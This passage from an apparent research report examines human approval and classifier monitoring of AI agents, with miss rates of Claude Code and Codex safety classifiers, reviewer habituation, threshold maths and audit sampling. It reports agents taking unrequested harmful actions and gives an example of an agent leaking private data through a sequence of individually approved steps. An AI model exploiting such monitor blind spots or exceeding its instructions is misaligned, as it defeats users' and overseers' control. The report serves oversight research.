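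The testers were not risking their own code, which probably made them less careful than people at work. Anthropic does not give the testers' false-alarm rate. Their hit rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles the vigilance decrement. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

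Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns auto mode off when working on live systems that customers depend on. If many users do the same, seriously harmful actions will be more common in manual sessions even if people review them well.

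Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. The agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

### How often the classifiers miss

Published miss rates depend heavily on what the testers counted as a real case.

| Classifier | Real cases | Missed | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 52 unauthorised actions from employees' sessions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
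| Claude Code | 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested separately |
| Claude Code | The dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% | Not given |
| Codex | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

The employees' sessions are the most realistic test, but they include only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17%.

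The false-alarm rates are not directly comparable. OpenAI's 0.9% covers only actions that leave the sandbox, and amounts to 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI also counts an action as harmless if a user approved it. Since users approve nearly everything, some of the blocks counted as false alarms may have been correct.

Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the real actions from employees' sessions that it should have flagged. A slower second stage reviews only the actions the first one flags. As expected when both stages must agree to block an action, false alarms fall to 0.4%, while misses rise to 17%.

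If one action in 1,000 is a real case, those final rates give about five false blocks for every hit. A false block need not stop the work, because the agent receives the reason and usually tries something else. Anthropic says the classifier is a large improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

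### From approving to interrupting

Many users had stopped approving individual steps before auto mode became the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and it typically lasts 45 seconds.

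Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption is a hit. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. The data do not show what share of dangerous actions they stopped.

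Not everyone who stops approving an agent's actions starts monitoring them instead. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they let agents run with little active monitoring, while 30.8% reviewed changes step by step. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

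*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not make the command's effect clear. The reports don't count sessions that went well, so they cannot show whether automatic approval is riskier than approving unclear prompts.

### Whether people notice a wrong step

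Better prompts help people judge an action, but they take longer to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke limits the user had set. Each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Typical decision time |
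| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

People refused more harmless actions when they had more information, but they also became better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. From the first row to the last, d′ rises from 1.26 to 1.77, and d_a (with a slope of 0.5) rises from 0.72 to 1.57. Most of the gain came from adding facts, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. At 33 seconds each, the 72 prompts in the coding task would take the programmer 40 minutes instead of 20. A programmer who expected nearly all of them to be harmless might not read them that closely.

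In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Supervision made them less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending tasks for this reason would also stop many harmless ones. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

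Checking the finished work gives people more time, but they may not use it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes had a defect that the automatic tests did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

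A visible failure seemed to make the programmers more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with failed tests, and only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people.

Helping people find errors faster does not necessarily help them find more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent gives its user. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new display, but their overall accuracy was about the same, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

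Reviewers may also grow more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while their detailed comments fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They may have learned to trust agents too much, or which of the agents' changes were safe.

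### When the danger is in the sequence

An agent's action may be dangerous only because of what came before it, whereas a bag at an airport can be judged by itself. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the full invoice data into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, the file name looks ordinary, and the final prompt doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to keep private.

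Actions that were unsafe because of the sequence were harder for the volunteers to judge. Even with a full log of earlier steps, they approved 29 of 80, compared with 10 of 40 actions that were unsafe in themselves. Arranging the facts around the combined effect reduced these numbers to 22 and 7, but made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30.

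Users may find it easier to see what an agent intends to do when they are asked to approve a larger piece of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans probably reflect a preference for another approach, so not all the rejections are hits, but they suggest that people read the plans. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 people worked with agents on long tasks. Confirming the work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

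Interrupting a sequence also leaves its earlier steps in place. If the programmer stops the agent halfway through the move to the new payment library, the shop may have code that works with neither library. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents save checkpoints, so that developers can undo unwanted effects instead of catching every problem beforehand. This works for edited files, but restoring a checkpoint cannot recall a sent email or make leaked data private again.

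Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they make up 0.8% of the actions agents take through its interface for developers. At that rate, the 1,000-action coding task would include about eight irreversible actions.

### Spending money and sending messages

Consumer agents ask for approval mainly before actions where a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. When OpenAI introduced its web-browsing agent Operator in January 2025, it said the agent should ask before submitting an order or sending an email, Futurism reported. OpenAI's help page for its later ChatGPT agent describes confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites.

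OpenAI's newer agents, called Dots, work continuously across the apps a user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. For purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which began rolling out in November 2026, the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains that the payment network issues a substitute card number only after this approval, so no purchase is made if the user does nothing.

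This prompt is easier to judge than most requests from a coding agent because it shows the result of the sequence in terms the user understands. The user still can't tell from it whether the agent overlooked a cheaper product. Dots can also make approved purchases with cards already saved on shops' websites, so Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends setting one spending rule for all payment methods. It also advises users to let a Dot draft emails but send them only after the user approves the exact wording and recipients.

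Some professional users make the same distinction. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health lets auto mode approve most of Claude Code's work, but not messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out.

The approval step for purchases may change. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you* reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve some purchases in advance. A purchase within those limits would then go through without further review by the user, who might not discover a mistake until the parcel arrived.

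## Setting thresholds and combining the two arrangements

A spending limit is a simple way to combine the two arrangements. The agent makes purchases below the limit without asking and waits for approval before making larger ones. Organisations can divide other kinds of cases in a similar way, but they first need to know when human review does more good than harm.

### When the machine should act alone

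Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing their expected costs. The calculation uses how likely each is to miss a real case or give a false alarm, the costs of wrong decisions, the benefits of right ones, and the base rate. It can also compare two modes of automation, such as a machine that acts alone and the same machine with a person clearing its alarms.

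For an arrangement with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, the expected cost per item is

p · Cmiss · (1 − H) + (1 − p) · Cfalse · F.

Here p is the base rate, Cmiss is how much worse it is to miss a real case than to catch it, and Cfalse is how much worse it is to stop a harmless item than to release it. Cfalse should include the time of the people stopped, even if the organisation does not pay for it. Let Ha and Fa be the rates when the machine acts alone, and Hh and Fh the rates when a person clears its alarms. The machine should act alone when

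p · Cmiss · (Ha − Hh) > (1 − p) · Cfalse · (Fa − Fh).

The left side is the harm avoided by catching more real cases, and the right side is the harm done by stopping more harmless items.

In the airport data from Huang and colleagues, Ha is 96.1% and Hh is 86.3%, while Fa is 19.7% and Fh is 1.9%. At a base rate of 1%, dropping human clearance would add about 9.7 hits and 1,758 false stops per 10,000 items. Dropping it is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 180 times as bad as a false stop. The table shows how this break-even ratio changes with the base rate.

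| Base rate | Extra hits per 10,000 items | Extra false stops | Break-even ratio | Break-even ratio with tired inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25.5% (as in the data) | 248 | 1,323 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 1,758 | 180 | 76 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 1,774 | 1,820 | 770 |
| One in a million | 0.001 | 1,776 | 1.8 million | 770,000 |

The last column is based on a study cited in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), in which radiologists' hit rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. If the inspectors' hit rate fell in the same proportion, they would uphold 76% of true alarms instead of 90%. Review would then lose more than twice as many real cases, which makes acting alone the better choice at a much lower ratio. Tired inspectors who instead upheld every alarm without looking would lose no hits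 but prevent no false stops, so the airport would be paying for review that had no effect.

Automatic action can be worthwhile even at a ratio of 1.8 million. If a needless search costs $5 in staff and passenger time, letting the machine act alone is worthwhile once an undetected bomb does more than about $9 million of harm on average. The loss of an airliner would far exceed that. This assumes the rates in the data hold for bombs, but most of the prohibited items were everyday things such as power banks, cosmetics and lighters. Missing a power bank is probably not 180 times as bad as a needless search, so an airport could reasonably let the machine act alone on explosives and have inspectors clear its other alarms.

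Reviewers' time also has a cost, Creview per review. Acting alone saves that amount on every alarm, which adds Creview · [p · Ha + (1 − p) · Fa] to the left side. At a base rate of 1%, if a review costs a twentieth as much as a false stop, the break-even ratio drops only from 180 to 170. Review time matters more when false stops cost little. Once a review costs more than about 86% as much as a false stop, it is not worth doing even if the reviewer's misses do no harm. A review could cost that much relative to a false stop if the stop is only a quick trace test.

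### Two thresholds instead of one

Reviewing a random half of the alarms cannot beat both reviewing all of them and reviewing none, for the same reason that upholding a random share could not. Partial review can do so only if reviewers get the cases where their judgment helps most.

A two-threshold design uses the detector's score to choose those cases. The operator first has to calibrate the score, which means converting it into a probability q that matches experience, so that about 5 in every 100 items with a q of 5% are real cases. The operator can then compare the expected costs of three actions:

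- release the item: q · Cmiss
- stop the item: (1 − q) · Cfalse
- review the item: Creview + q · (1 − h) · Cmiss + (1 − q) · f · Cfalse

As before, h is the chance that the reviewer upholds a true alarm, and f is the chance that the reviewer upholds a false one. Releasing has the lowest expected loss when q is very low, stopping does when q is high, and review may in between. The table shows the thresholds when a false stop counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 180 and a review as 0.05.

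| Reviewer | Release below | Stop above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.03% | 95% |
| Upholds 90% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 0.09% | 4.5% |
| Tired: upholds 76% of true alarms and 10% of false ones | 0.11% | 1.9% |

If the reviewer makes fairly ordinary mistakes, the upper threshold falls from 95% to 4.5%. For an item with a 10% chance of being harmful, the expected loss from sending it to a reviewer who dismisses one true alarm in ten is about twice that from stopping it. When misses are very harmful, reviewers should therefore see mainly the less suspicious of the flagged items, and the machine should stop the rest.

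*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) shows how to choose the two thresholds when reviewers can check only a fixed number of items. Muric and Minton try many pairs of thresholds, discard those that need too much review, and keep the pair with the best result. If both kinds of error are equally bad, reviewers should get the items with probabilities closest to 50%. Their formal objective counts only the real cases caught, so stopping every item would maximise it. Their results for F1, which combines the hit rate with PPV, are more useful.

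In Muric and Minton's simulations, the best achievable F1 was about 0.93 when reviewers could check 20% of items, and further review improved it by less and less. On scores from the company's software for matching duplicate records, F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. However, they did not know which of those pairs really matched. They assumed that the scores were calibrated and the reviewers perfect, so the result illustrates the method but is not a test of the system's accuracy. Assuming perfect reviewers can also put the upper threshold in the wrong place, as the table above shows.

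Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested a two-threshold design in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and could look things up online. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. In the first stage, 1,501 people saw these estimates and judged 30 statements each. When the estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

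The researchers used the first-stage results to predict the accuracy of several designs. The best design let the AI decide the statements outside that range and left the rest to people.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People, without the AI's estimates | 67.3% |
| People, with a three-level version of the estimates | 73.2% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the full estimates | 73.5% |
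| AI when confident; people otherwise, without the estimates | 74.8% |
| AI when confident; people otherwise, with the estimates | 75.1% |

They then tested all of these except AI alone on new participants, and each came within 1.6 percentage points of its predicted accuracy. Most of the benefit came from dividing the work. Showing people the AI's estimates for the uncertain statements made no detectable difference.

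Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the results of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best design would still leave some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might contribute more. The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Even so, the band for human review should shrink as the AI improves, and an organisation that set its thresholds for an older model may be paying for review that no longer helps.

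Poorly calibrated confidence scores can undo much of the reduction in reviewers' work. The software in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which classifies surface defects in manufacturing, could act on its own only when its confidence was at least 90%, so it sent 237 of 270 test items to people. Both of its mistakes were among the 14 items with confidence below 60%, and it was right about all 223 items between 60% and 90%. A 60% threshold would have caught the same two mistakes with 14 reviews.

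That threshold is easy to pick in hindsight and might do worse on new items. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing thresholds on one dataset and testing them on an unused one. If no threshold meets the requirements for both errors and review capacity, the machine should not act alone, and its operators should not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

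### Graded alarms

Alarms of different strengths, often called likelihood alarms, can also show reviewers how certain the machine's judgment is. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared these with plain alarms in a simulated subway checkpoint. The analysis covered 18 graduate students, six at each level of machine reliability (70%, 80% and 90% of judgments correct). Each student judged 100 images with each type of alarm, and 30% of the images contained a forbidden item such as a knife or a gun.

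The plain alarm labelled each image "Danger" or "Safe". The graded alarm had two more labels for images about which the machine was less sure. At 90% reliability, the machine's settings implied these numbers:

| Graded label | Images per 100 | Images with a forbidden item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Danger | 27 | 24 |
| Warning | 7 | 3 |
| Possible safe | 9 | 2 |
| Safe | 57 | 1 |

With plain alarms, the students' d′ was about 70% higher than the machine's at 70% reliability, 41% higher at 80% and 11% higher at 90%. With graded alarms at 90% reliability, their d′ was 1.87, compared with the machine's 2.56, so they would have done better to follow the machine's advice without looking at the images. The two types of alarm did not differ significantly at the lower levels of reliability.

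Zhou suggests that when a machine is nearly always right, extra labels mostly add confusion. But only 16 of the 100 images had one of the two uncertain labels. A student who followed the confident labels and guessed at random on those 16 would have had a d′ of about 2.4. The students must also have made mistakes on images with confident labels, perhaps because the uncertain ones made them doubt the machine in general. The group had six people, so chance may also have affected the result.

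Earlier evidence was more favorable to graded alarms. In the flight-like experiment described above, grading the alarms led students to check more true ones and fewer false ones. Those students were busy with other tasks and had to decide which alarms to check, whereas Zhou's students looked at every image and had up to nine seconds for each. Grading probably helps more with choosing what to examine than with judging an item already on the screen.

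Graded alarms may also be more useful when real cases are rare. If the base rate were 1% and the machine's error rates stayed the same, about one "Danger" label in 6 would be true, and about one "Warning" in 58. A plain alarm would combine them into a single signal that was true about one time in 12. Zhou's experiment doesn't show how reviewers would respond to that difference. The fact-checking experiment suggests that a few levels are enough, since people did about as well with three levels as with the full range of probabilities.

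Zhou also tested what the paper calls an "automated decision", in which the machine hid the images it judged safe and students rechecked only the rest. In this report's terms, that is automatic clearance with human-cleared alarms. Zhou did not compare its d′ with that of the other two types, because hiding images changes the task. Students in the 90% group rated it highest on all five measures of trust, although only the difference in perceived reliability was statistically significant. Students in the 70% group did not want to rely on it. These preferences seem sensible, but they don't show how many forbidden items each arrangement would have caught.

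### Passing cases to people who are already busy

Thresholds that suit a quiet hour may send reviewers too many cases in a busy one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the reviewers' available time. In the 1% airport example, if the inspectors have only half of the 8.5 hours they need, they must skip half of the alarms or spend 7.5 seconds on each. When promotion left patent examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

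Machine-learning researchers have worked on "learning to defer" since about 2018. They train a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a person. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), in most of this work the system learned its rule in advance from a fixed set of past cases. Newer methods adjust the rule as the system runs and account for how busy or tired the reviewers are.

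*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can either answer a question itself or send it to a queue for an expert. The model should defer when the expected penalty for a wrong answer is greater than the penalty for a review plus the penalty for the delay it adds. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a wrong answer, 10 for a review and 1 for each round of waiting. If the expert finishes a case in half of the rounds, a question waits one round on average when the queue is empty and 19 rounds when nine others are ahead of it. The model should then defer if its chance of being wrong is above 11% with an empty queue, or above 29% with nine questions waiting. Both thresholds would be higher if more questions were still arriving, because deferring would make those wait longer too.

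This rule minimises the total cost, but it makes the model act on more of its doubtful answers when experts are busiest. That makes sense for homework questions, but when screening for bombs, it may be better to respond to a long queue by stopping more items automatically or calling in another reviewer.

Another problem is that a system that learns from its reviewers gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the question to them. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence. There is a 34% chance that the first three answers reviewed at that level are all correct. If the system then treats the model as always right at that level, it will stop deferring those questions and never get the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming a low accuracy until enough reviews support a higher one. In their tests on mathematical and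 medical questions, taking account of the queue made no difference when the expert could keep up, but greatly reduced costs when the expert could not. The experts in these tests are always right, so the results do not show what happens when hurried experts make mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues address reviewer fatigue rather than queues. Their system, FALCON, counts the cases a reviewer has judged in a session and sends fewer as the reviewer's accuracy declines, while keeping the total within set limits. Using simulated reviewers, they compared FALCON with four older methods on accuracy averaged over different divisions of the work. On one set of images, FALCON beat the best older method by 0.8 percentage points when reviewers stayed accurate throughout, by 3.8 when they tired normally and by 5.0 when they tired quickly.

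The simulated reviewers make mistakes at random, whereas real reviewers tend to fail on cases that are also hard for the machine, so the simulated benefit of handing work back and forth is probably too large. The simulation also treats every case as equally tiring. Airport screeners in the field study described earlier kept up their hit rate for much of an hour at an average pace, so an organisation should measure how its own reviewers tire before it adopts such a system.

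### Checking a system while it runs

Under either design, an organisation's everyday records leave out the most important errors, because nobody looks at items the machine releases and people may never examine those it stops automatically. To find these errors, the organisation should draw random samples of both and have reviewers judge them without knowing what the machine decided. It should mix the samples into the reviewers' ordinary work, because people who know they are auditing "safe" items may look less carefully.

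At a 1% base rate, about 5% of the airport machine's alarms are real. Checking a sample of 400 automatic stops would measure that share to within about 2 percentage points and, at 15 seconds each, would take less than two hours.

Misses are much harder to measure. In the same example, the machine releases 7,958 of every 10,000 items, and about four of those are real cases, or one in 2,025. If m is the miss rate among released items, the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one miss is

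n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − m) ≈ 3 / m.

That is about 6,100 items, or 25 hours of review. Finding no misses in a sample of that size would show only that the miss rate is probably below one in 2,000. *RobustDefect-LLM* has the same problem with a smaller sample. All 33 of its automatic decisions were correct, but the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy starts at 89.4%, so the true error rate could still be about one in ten.

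Noticing a change takes an even larger sample. Suppose the airport wants to know if the machine's miss rate has doubled. In a sample of 18,200 released items, it should expect about nine misses normally and 18 after a doubling. If it investigates whenever it finds 15 or more, it will notice a doubling 79% of the time and investigate needlessly 4% of the time when the rate hasn't changed. The audit takes 76 hours, and longer if the auditors overlook some misses.

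Auditors can save time by sampling more heavily from released items that scored just below the threshold. If the highest-scoring tenth of released items contains 80% of the misses, about one in 250 of those items is a miss. Auditors would then need to review only about 2,300 of them, which would take under ten hours, to expect to find nine misses. They should still sample some of the lower-scoring items, because the machine may give a new kind of threat a very low score.

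Reviewers' performance needs to be measured as well as the machine's. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends recording how often reviewers accept the machine's mistakes, how often they change its correct answers, how long they take, how often they agree with each other and how many cases they leave unresolved. It does not test these measures on people.

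The share of overrides that are correct can be misleading by itself. In the 1% example, inspectors who review every alarm reverse about 1,768 stops per 10,000 items. Of those reversals, 99.4% are right, and the other ten or so release real cases. If a miss is 180 times as bad as a false stop, these overrides only break even. In general, overrides do more good than harm when the share that are right is greater than Cmiss / (Cmiss + Cfalse).

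To measure that share, the airport has to search a random sample of the bags whose alarms inspectors dismissed. About one in 180 of them holds a prohibited item, so 1,600 searches should find about nine. An audit of everything the machine releases would require far more checks, although each search takes longer than a look at an image. The airport can spread the searches over several months and use the real mistakes it finds in training. The searches don't measure misses among the bags that the machine never flagged, which need their own sample.
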